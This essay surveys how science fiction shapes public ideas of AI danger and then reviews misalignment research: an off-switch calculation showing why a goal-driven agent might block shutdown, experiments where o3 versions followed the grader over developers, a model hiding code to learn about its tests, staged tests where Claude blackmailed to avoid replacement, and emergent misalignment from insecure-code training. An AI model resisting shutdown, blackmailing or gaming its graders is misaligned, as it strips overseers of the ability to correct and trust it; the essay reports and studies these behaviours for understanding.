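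A picture of Ultron exposes people to very little science fiction. It has no plot, and someone who has never seen the film may not know that he wants to destroy humanity. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues came closer to a real test by showing people an entire film. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with his service robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who go to interview the inventor of a time machine.

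Students who had watched the robot film said they had a much clearer idea of how a humanlike robot could help elderly people. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large in an online survey about two weeks later. But their average willingness to use or buy such a robot was only 0.16 points higher immediately after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

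Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect on willingness of about 0.3 points at both times. They reach it in three steps:

1. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robot.
2. Students with a clearer idea were more likely to feel that such robots fitted their own principles.
3. Students who felt this were more willing to use one.

Random assignment supports only the first step. The other two are correlations between questionnaire answers, and a student who already liked the idea of robot carers could have scored high on both. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer picture of a technology may also put some people off, which would hide the benefit in the overall result, and that their sample may have been too small to detect an overall effect.

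The experiment is good evidence that a film can leave people with a lasting idea of what a machine would do, which is part of a folk model, but weak evidence that a film changes whether they want the machine. It also can't show whether a frightening film makes people afraid of AI, because the robot in this film is a pleasant companion to Frank.

### Disaster is easier to picture

Fiction may affect what people can imagine more than what they believe. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) explored this possibility by interviewing 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected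 to happen.

Students imagined the bad futures as stories. One described people fleeing and fighting robots while "everything is in flames", and thought the scene probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. Another answered, "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were vaguer or more ordinary. Students hoped for better health care and education, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes. More than half said the bad future was easier to imagine, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call an "imagination gap".

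Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had also brought it up. The stories also reach people who have not seen the films, through jokes, internet images and conversation. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said.

Most of the students did not expect the films to come true. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Students usually thought the films exaggerate a real problem, and they tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed too negative. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may also dismiss a real danger because it sounds like the plot of a film.

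A participant in one of Nader and colleagues' focus groups avoided that mistake. After the group watched clips from *Terminator 2*, this person was the only one to call doomsday scenarios realistic, but treated the film only as something to disagree with. In their scenario, a system that is brilliant in one way and stupid in another destroys the world by accident while trying to optimise some product, which is much closer to misalignment than to a robot revolt.

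Students in the second wave of interviews relied less on fiction. In the first wave, many had never used an advanced AI system, and several mentioned Siri but did not think it was really AI. By 2024, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought that using the new systems showed the films were exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk so fluently.

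Vicsek and Pinter blame much of the imagination gap on a lack of hopeful stories, but their interviews can't establish that. All the students lived in a culture full of these films, so there was no comparison group without that exposure. Disasters may simply make better stories. One student pointed out that a future in which everyone is happy offers less drama, which would explain both why studios make frightening films and why students find frightening futures easier to describe. The two waves of interviews also involved different students, and both AI and the news about it changed between them.

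General opinions may also change slowly in response to personal experience. In April 2023, when many people had hardly used a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues ran an experiment in which some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with one. Their paper, *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, reports that the conversation did not shift sentiment about AI as a whole. If talking to a real AI system doesn't change general opinions, watching a two-hour film about an imaginary one may not either.

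### Japan and the friendly robot

Comparing countries might reveal effects that build up over a lifetime, which short experiments can't detect. Japan is the usual example. Many commentators think Japanese people are more at ease with machines because one of the country's best-loved fictional robots, Astro Boy, is a hero, while Hollywood's most famous robot is probably the Terminator. The 20-country survey seems to support them, since Japan was among the least fearful countries and the United States among the most.

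The rest of that ranking is harder to explain with stories. Turkey also had a low level of fear, but nobody attributes that to its cartoons, and the United States was the only Western country among the three most fearful. Income doesn't explain the ranking well either, because Turkey is much poorer than Japan but ranked close to it, while the United States is rich and ranked at the opposite end.

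National storytelling traditions are also less separate than the contrast between Japan and the West implies. Vicsek and Pinter cite cross-national research that finds Western influence on ideas of AI and robots around the world, with the clearest local differences in certain Asian countries. None of the Hungarian students in their study mentioned Hungarian science fiction. Japanese audiences have also seen the *Terminator* films, and the Japanese film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) features a program that hacks into people's minds. Americans grew up with friendly robots such as C-3PO and Data.

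People's general view of science may matter more to their opinion of AI than the robots they imagine. *Conditional Values* (2026) uses survey answers from many settings to predict who has a favourable view of AI. The belief that science and technology bring benefits was the best predictor in the pooled data, and it ranked among the ten best predictors in individual countries more often than any other. Removing that question lowered the model's accuracy by about 0.02 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The link varied in strength between settings and was negative in one, though that estimate was imprecise.

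This belief could also help explain the friendly robots in some countries' fiction. People who expect technology to improve life may, for that reason, both write kinder stories about machines and fear AI less. This would again be self-selection, but at the level of a country.

It is still unclear whether countries with friendlier robot stories fear AI less once income, trust in science and experience with AI are taken into account. Twenty countries are too few to separate these influences reliably, and a fair test would also need a way to score how friendly each country's robot stories are. The type of fear also matters, because someone who grew up loving Astro Boy might not fear a robot revolt but still object to an AI judge. Researchers could learn more by comparing people within Japan who grew up with different amounts of robot fiction, if they could also account for why some watched more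 of it.

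## Where common ideas of machine minds go wrong about misalignment

Wherever people get their ideas of machine minds, they use them to draw conclusions about danger. Four such arguments are easy to recognise:

- A machine would harm people only out of hostility. Hostility needs feelings and machines have none, so they are safe.
- A clever enough machine will wake up, resent its servitude and revolt.
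- Machines value efficiency and people are inefficient, so machines will get rid of people.
- Machines follow orders to the letter, so people only have to word their orders carefully.

Two of these arguments are comforting and two are alarming, and each contains a mistake about how misalignment works.

### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with it and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by reason, with some explanations counted under more than one.

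| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not sentient, clever or autonomous enough | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

Only about 30 people mentioned control and 17 mentioned sentience or ability. The most common reason was that problems such as climate change or nuclear war matter more, which requires no theory of machine minds. The sample also did not represent the country, so these figures are rough.

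The comments are still useful because some spell out the comforting arguments. One person saw no reason for AI systems to take over, since "they don't experience actual emotion". Another thought AI would do only what people had programmed it to do. A third admitted to not understanding AI very well but didn't see why people couldn't just shut off the computer.

The survey can't show how common the alarming arguments are. Rethink Priorities analysed comments only from people who rejected the statement, and someone who expects a robot revolt would probably have agreed with it. The researchers also warn that people may think of their reasons after making up their minds.

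### Danger without hostility

The comment about emotion is a short version of an argument with three premises:

1. A machine will harm people only if it is hostile to them.
2. Only something with feelings can be hostile.
3. Machines have no feelings.

If all three were true, machines would be safe. The third is probably true of present systems, and the second is reasonable if hostility means anger or hatred. But the first is false, because the agent in the insurance office sent several hundred customers wrong decisions without feeling anything about them.

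The argument for a revolt also has three premises:

1. A machine that becomes intelligent enough will become conscious.
2. A conscious machine will resent serving people.
3. A machine that resents people will revolt.

Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001*, believed something close to the first two. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) quotes him as saying that most advanced computer theorists thought a machine more intelligent than people would inevitably develop "fear, love, hate, envy". Nobody has shown that intelligence brings consciousness, and a conscious creature need not resent its work, since sheepdogs seem to enjoy herding.

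The argument for safety and the argument for a revolt both rest on the belief that a machine would turn on people only if it had hostile feelings. The first argument starts from this belief, and in the second it explains why the trouble starts only once the machine becomes conscious. Anyone who thinks the danger begins with consciousness will watch for signs of suffering or self-awareness, and may overlook an unfeeling program that has just switched off an alert. This applies even to those who accept, perhaps correctly, that resentment is just one possible motive.

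Some experts defend a better version of the argument for safety. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. *The Selfish Machine* raises the possibility that selection pressures could act on AI too. Developers do copy the systems that perform well and abandon the rest.

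LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence alone doesn't make anything want power. Their point doesn't settle whether resisting people could help a machine achieve a goal they gave it.

### The off-switch calculation

Suppose an AI agent compares outcomes by points, and finishing its task is worth 100. There is a 20% chance that somebody will shut it down before it finishes, which would leave it with zero. The agent can block the shutdown, but doing so loses it 5 points.

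value of allowing shutdown = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

value of blocking shutdown = 100 − 5 = 95

An agent that chooses the higher number blocks the shutdown without hating the people at the switch or fearing death. It counts those people only as a 20% risk to the task and ignores any harm they suffer. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal here, because it matters only for finishing the task.

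More generally, if the task is worth V, the chance of shutdown is p and blocking costs c, the agent does better by blocking whenever

c < p × V

In this example the limit is 20 points, so a cost of 5 is well below it.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell put a starker version to LeCun. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best way to fetch the coffee then includes pressing the button, however small the chance of a shutdown, because pressing it doesn't reduce the robot's reward. Russell listed what he had left out: "No hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

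### Assumptions that change the answer

LeCun, Zador and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested several reasons why a real machine might behave differently. Each reason can be added to the example. The numbers in the first column are illustrative.

| Added assumption | Allow shutdown | Block shutdown | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 95 | Block |
| The task is already finished, so nothing more is at stake | 0 | −5 | Allow |
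| The agent loses 30 points for interfering with the switch | 80 | 65 | Allow |
| There is a 25% chance that people notice the interference and stop the agent for it | 80 | 70 | Allow |
| People step in only when finishing would do harm, which the agent counts as −100 | 80 | 55 | Allow |

LeCun pointed out that a robot sent on a single errand, such as delivering coffee, has no more reason to protect itself once the errand is done. But an agent with the job of making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example from another participant, never finishes its job, so it always has a reason to protect itself.

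LeCun also thought that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards such as the 30-point penalty, which he compared to building cars without brakes. Russell replied that companies give powerful systems the wrong objective all the time. He took LeCun's remark that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier as an admission that clicks had been the wrong objective. Besides, a penalty covers only what its designers thought of. An agent that loses points for touching the switch, for example, may do just as well by sending its supervisor to a meeting.

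Zador objected that people would retaliate. In the example, a risk of more than 15% makes blocking a bad choice. But this protection depends on people's ability to catch the agent, and it weakens as AI systems get better at hiding what they do.

The last row comes from an approach of Russell's that Bengio said he liked, in which the machine is unsure what people want. If the machine takes an attempt to stop it as evidence that something is wrong, it has a reason to let people stop it. This works only if the machine already gives weight to people's wishes, which a misaligned machine may not do.

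The result therefore depends on how people build the agent. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control and need no ambition to survive. The calculation is compatible with that, as long as every system is properly designed. Bengio thought the real disagreement might be about this condition. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell did not want to risk humanity's existence on the remaining 0.1%.

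### Does a chatbot want to survive?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that intelligent things make this kind of calculation. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she points out that a person fetching someone a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. One reply is that people have many other goals, along with manners and a fear of prison, and these work like the penalties in the table. But Mitchell is right that arithmetic can't show how a language model will behave.

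In a July 2025 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers planned to replace it. He concluded that it really didn't want them to shut it down. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in one of Anthropic's safety documents. Quanta Magazine matches the story to a test by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered.

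The chatbot was told that nothing but its goal mattered, which makes it hard to believe that it wanted to live for its own sake. That instruction doesn't count against the off-switch calculation, which starts from a goal someone has given the machine. But telling a system that nothing else matters is like removing every safeguard, so we can learn little from the test about what the chatbot would have done under ordinary instructions.

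The agent in the calculation doesn't care about existing, but it has a reason to stop people from switching it off until it finishes its task. After that it has no such reason, whereas an animal would keep trying to survive. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that a machine would need something like a living body, which it constantly had to maintain, before it could care about surviving. He said such a machine would care about existing first and about its tasks second. He may well be right about caring, but anyone trying to switch off the agent before it finishes its task has the same problem as with a machine that does care.

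### Efficient at what?

The third argument also has a simple form:

1. Machines value efficiency.
2. People are inefficient.
3. Anything that values efficiency will remove what is inefficient.

The trouble is that efficiency is not something a machine can pursue by itself. It is a relation between a goal and the means of reaching it:

efficiency = result achieved ÷ resources used

Nobody can calculate whether people are inefficient without first choosing a goal. If the goal is to close insurance claims, a clerk who closes 20 a day is inefficient compared with a program that closes 2,000. If the goal is to make a grieving customer feel heard, the clerk may be far better. And if the goal is for people to have good lives, getting rid of them achieves nothing.

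LeCun and Zador similarly write, in an article that Turing Post quotes, that intelligence does not provide a goal, "merely the means to achieve it".

A related argument is more serious. A powerful system might have a goal that leaves people out, and people might get in the way by using land or energy that would help it reach that goal, or by trying to interfere. The usual example, which Mitchell mentions, is a machine that makes paper clips and gathers ever more power and resources to make more of them. A wasteful paper-clip machine could be just as dangerous as an efficient one, since the danger comes from its goal and its power.

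Mitchell, like Ted Chiang, thinks people get this picture from big corporations. That may be why the fear sounds familiar, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the fear. Russell cites fossil-fuel companies as an example of the same problem, because they can do great damage without hating anyone, just by pursuing profit.

### Understanding an order and acting on it

People who trust in careful orders reason roughly like this:

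1. A machine does exactly what its orders say.
2. It therefore does harm only if someone words the orders badly or means harm by them.
3. People can learn to word their orders well.

The first premise fits a conventional program, but developers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line. They train the model and then find out what it does. A company can block many bad answers without controlling what produces them. One participant in the Rethink Priorities survey argued instead that companies clearly control exactly what AI does, because most of them have managed to filter out illegal and sexual content.

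Language models are also much better at understanding loosely worded requests than the enchanted broom in Goethe's ballad. If someone pastes in a wedding speech and types "make this shorter", a chatbot doesn't delete every word. But a model that understands what people want can still be misaligned, because it may not act on that understanding, just as a swindler often knows exactly what the victim wants and doesn't provide it.

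*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems follow their developers or the grader, the automatic process that scores their answers in training. These are hard to tell apart because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that seeks a high score behaves just like one that does what its developers want.

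To separate them, the researchers took earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run meant only to improve its abilities, with no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. Others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

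| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leaders preferred honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty and leaders preferred finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version of the model mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it acknowledged in its written reasoning that this conflicted with what its developers intended. Stating those intentions more carefully would not have helped much, because the model already understood them. The result also does not depend on the model having feelings. A reward in training is a number that developers use to adjust the model, and a model can learn to pursue it without enjoying it.

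The experiment used unfinished versions of an older model, so it doesn't show that the public version of o3 would have broken its promises as often. The trend also varied between tasks. But Højmark and colleagues list similar signs in newer systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator METR found that the model had hidden code in its submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. Safety tests are graded too, so a model that pursues good scores could also do well on them for the wrong reason.

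### Failures without a steady goal

The off-switch calculation describes an agent that consistently picks the better option, but many AI failures are more haphazard. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by asking models each question many times, usually at least 30. Statisticians call the error bias when a model always gives the same wrong answer, and variance when its answers are scattered.

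error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

An incoherence of 0 means that the model always errs in the same way, while 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction.

The models answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and they fixed software. The longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time. That doesn't look like a settled wish to survive, although the model was only talking about disconnection, not facing it.

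Model size had a less consistent effect. In one family of models, larger versions made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as incoherent as those of smaller versions, or more so. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to often resemble industrial accidents and less often involve the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics soon objected to the word "incoherent". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM argues that the technical definition has little to do with the ordinary meaning. A model that achieves its aim 999 times in a thousand could still score as almost completely incoherent if its mistakes are unpredictable. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* adds that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

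In replies to RobertM, members of the research team agreed that the term had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications for AI far more capable than people. They still maintained that errors tend to be less consistent on longer tasks.

Haphazard errors and reward-seeking can occur in the same model. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought training had rewarded roughly the right thing. If training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that consistent errors will dominate as models improve. The o3 experiment seems closer to that case, since the model followed the grader more reliably after more training. A company's agent could usually game its targets and occasionally do something that serves no purpose. A model may also misbehave for a third reason, by acting out a villain from its training text.

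### What AI experts believe

People who work on AI also disagree about whether it is just a tool. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI system that behaves badly.

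About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. People could agree with this because they have reasoned that an AI can't achieve its goals if it is switched off, or because they expect machines to become conscious.

Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find some of the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying switched on. The detailed results show that only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Field's abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

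Respondents who knew the concept were less likely to expect AI to remain a tool without goals (29% compared with 41%). Field suggests that some experts are sceptical about AI risk because they don't know the research. Concern could also lead people to the research, since those who worry about a danger have more reason to read about it. The sample included AI safety researchers, who would know the term and share the concern, and only about 10% of the people Field invited took part. Reading a short passage about AI risk barely changed anyone's opinion.

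Unfamiliarity with the argument can't explain every dismissal of it. LeCun told Russell that he understood it, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build such machines yet foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives".

### Is the risk like *The Terminator*?

Many people who warn about AI dislike comparisons with *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger at length, complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

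skluug, a pseudonymous writer who quotes both of them in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they have the films wrong. In the first film, the defence network Skynet decides to exterminate people because it "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet fights back. On this reading, the films tell a violent version of the off-switch story.

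skluug grants that the time travel is absurd and that some researchers expect a different kind of disaster. But the basic worry is the same, that people may build something more powerful than themselves which doesn't share their goals. Speakers who deny the resemblance and then describe machines wiping out humanity will only confuse their listeners.

skluug is right about Skynet's motive, but the films also encourage the mistake Piper was worried about. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware before anyone tries to pull the plug, so a viewer can easily conclude that the danger began when the machine woke up. And if Piper, who writes about AI risk, associates such stories with loathing, many casual viewers probably do too.

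Advocates may overestimate how often people dismiss the risk because it sounds like a film. Only 2.9% of those who rejected the extinction statement, about ten people, mentioned science fiction. The statement doesn't mention films, though, so the survey can't show how people would react to a speaker who does.

Teresa Heffernan also argues that the fear of superintelligent machines itself comes from reading fiction literally. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage, and cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which people become so afraid of evolving machines that they destroy 271 years' worth of inventions. Butler meant the comparison between machines and living things to be a bad analogy. Stanley Kubrick later consulted AI scientists about *2001*, and the film's computer, HAL, went on to inspire AI researchers.

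Heffernan also argues that worrying about rogue machines lets people in the industry avoid facing the damage that they and their companies do to society and the environment.

Hermann (2021) argues more narrowly, in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, that science fiction tells dramatic stories for a human audience and does not try to forecast or assess technology. Writers often make AI humanlike or autonomous because the drama needs it. A program that disables an alert because training rewarded it for finishing its work would offer little drama. Hermann's point is compatible with skluug's, since a film can accurately depict the conflict over the off switch and still give the AI a mind that the danger doesn't require.

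Heffernan shows that fiction influenced some of the people who first worried about AI, but an idea can come from a novel and still be correct. The off-switch calculation doesn't depend on fiction, and the o3 experiment measured what a model did. There was less evidence of this kind in 2023, when she wrote that fiction often stood in for proof. Her point about responsibility is harder to dismiss. If a company trains a system to pursue the wrong reward, the company is to blame for the result, even if the system behaves like one in a film.

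## How stories about AI affect the behaviour of AI models

Language models learn from human writing, including science fiction, film reviews and years of argument about whether AI will kill everyone. The machines in films therefore have some connection to real ones, though people who correct folk models of AI often say they have none.

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. To predict a story well, it has to infer what each character wants and would do next. In post-training, developers adjust the model to behave as a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training picks out and refines one such character, the assistant. On this view, someone who talks to a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

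Marks and his two co-authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In one of their examples, they had Claude Opus 4 continue a line of reasoning that began with a reminder not to reveal its "secret goal of", and the model added "making paperclips". They think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training rewarded this goal, but the paper-clip machine is a common example in writing about AI risk. Because the opening words strongly invited the model to name a secret goal, its answer shows that it draws on such writing to portray a villain, not that it had any such plan.

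Researchers use the term self-fulfilling misalignment for the possibility that text about misbehaving AI makes later AI systems more likely to misbehave. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies it, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that the misbehaviour found so far closely matches what people predicted online. Perhaps they predicted correctly, perhaps researchers find only what they look for, or perhaps the predictions helped cause the behaviour.

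### Four models trained on different text

To test whether text about AI affects how models behave, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained their own models from scratch and varied only that text. A finished chatbot can't provide this comparison, because nobody knows how it would have behaved if it had been trained on different text. Each of the study's models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

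The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and passages about hostile artificial characters such as HAL, together about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of documents written by language models. These documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots, and made up about 1% of the two models' training. In one model's documents, AI systems facing important decisions acted against people's intentions, and in the other's they behaved well.

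The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. One question is based on AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. In it, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents about them so that they could test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

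| Text about AI in training | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to have made the models worse, since removing it lowered both rates. The extra documents about misaligned AI had a smaller harmful effect than one might expect, raising the rate by six points on the questions they covered and not changing it on the others. Even the model trained on these documents gave misaligned answers only about 50% of the time, roughly what random choice would produce, so it did not favour the misaligned option overall.

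The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. A model trained on almost no text about AI has seen few examples of such decisions, which may be why adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which included safety examples. When also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still gave misaligned answers to 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target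 in post-training. But when they added the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training.

So frightening text about AI doesn't simply make AI worse. The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from fiction, because the researchers removed and added factual and fictional text together. The models were also far smaller than leading chatbots, went through simpler post-training than a large company would use, and only had to choose between two written answers, which is much easier than handling a real crisis.

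### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's best-known example of model misbehaviour comes from a staged test. A model working as an email assistant at a fictional company reads that the company is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 turned to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, and models from other companies sometimes did the same. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers had deliberately limited the model's options to failure or harm. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an AI office assistant would blackmail anyone.

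In a longer technical post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three explanations:

1. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
2. Training meant to improve its other abilities had generalised badly.
3. Safety training had gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI.

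Anthropic's researchers now think a gap in Claude 4's safety training largely explains why the model acted out dramatic stories. Almost all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, such as an email account. When a prompt was unfamiliar, the model treated it as the start of a dramatic story and continued it.

One piece of evidence comes from a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, and significantly more often when the AI had another name. The off-switch calculation can't explain this difference, because the value of blocking a shutdown doesn't depend on the machine's name. The result would make sense if safety training had improved a character called Claude but left other fictional AIs mostly unchanged.

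Yet models that chose blackmail often reasoned much like the agent in that calculation. One model, whose goal was to serve American interests, wrote that it could not do so if it were decommissioned. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that fictional machines resist being switched off for this reason, and that real ones would too. Both explanations could be true, since a model may take the role of a cornered AI from stories and that character's reasoning may still be sound.

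To change the model's predictions about how an AI behaves, Kutasov and colleagues then trained it on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In other experiments, the benefit of such training lasted through further training with rewards.

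Examples of good behaviour were more useful when they included the reasons for it. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations similar to those in three staged tests reduced misbehaviour across the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

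Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. However, a model can do well on the test and still behave badly elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

### What the headlines left out

News reports gave a simpler account. Leistner, in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, wrote that the company thought fictional stories online had caused the behaviour. Ars Technica (2026) ran the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, and The Next Web (2026) wrote that "Claude did what the stories said it would do". Anthropic had encouraged this reading with a post on X that traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays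 AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

The technical post is more cautious, saying that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. A direct test would need a version of Claude trained without science fiction, and the post doesn't describe one. The experiment with positive stories shows that such stories can reduce blackmail, but they could do so even if science fiction didn't cause it. Kutasov and his colleagues are also unsure which feature of the stories helped.

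Factual writing about AI may affect models' behaviour as much as fiction does. Transformer reports that Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because its training data included transcripts from Anthropic's published research on deception. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

Blaming fiction also draws attention away from the gaps in safety training, which were Anthropic's responsibility. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post on X in which the company admitted that its post-training at the time was making the problem neither worse nor better. Some of the gaps were fairly easy to narrow. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises reduced misbehaviour, even though the model never needed the tools.

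### From bad code to a villain

A model can also start to sound like a villain after training that has nothing to do with AI or blackmail. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code that was not labelled as unsafe. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when the researchers asked the model about other things, it said that AI should enslave humans and advised someone who was tired of their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

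The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The model gave malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. According to Futurism, the modified model also said it admired the AI in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream", which keeps five people alive to torture them.

Marks and colleagues explain this in terms of who would write such code. Someone who puts security holes in a program without being asked is more likely to be malicious than to be a competent, honest assistant. Training on the code therefore makes the model's character more like that person's, which affects its answers about marriage as well as programming. This explanation fits the finding that the same training doesn't make the model broadly malicious when the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code, since an honest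 assistant might write it if asked.

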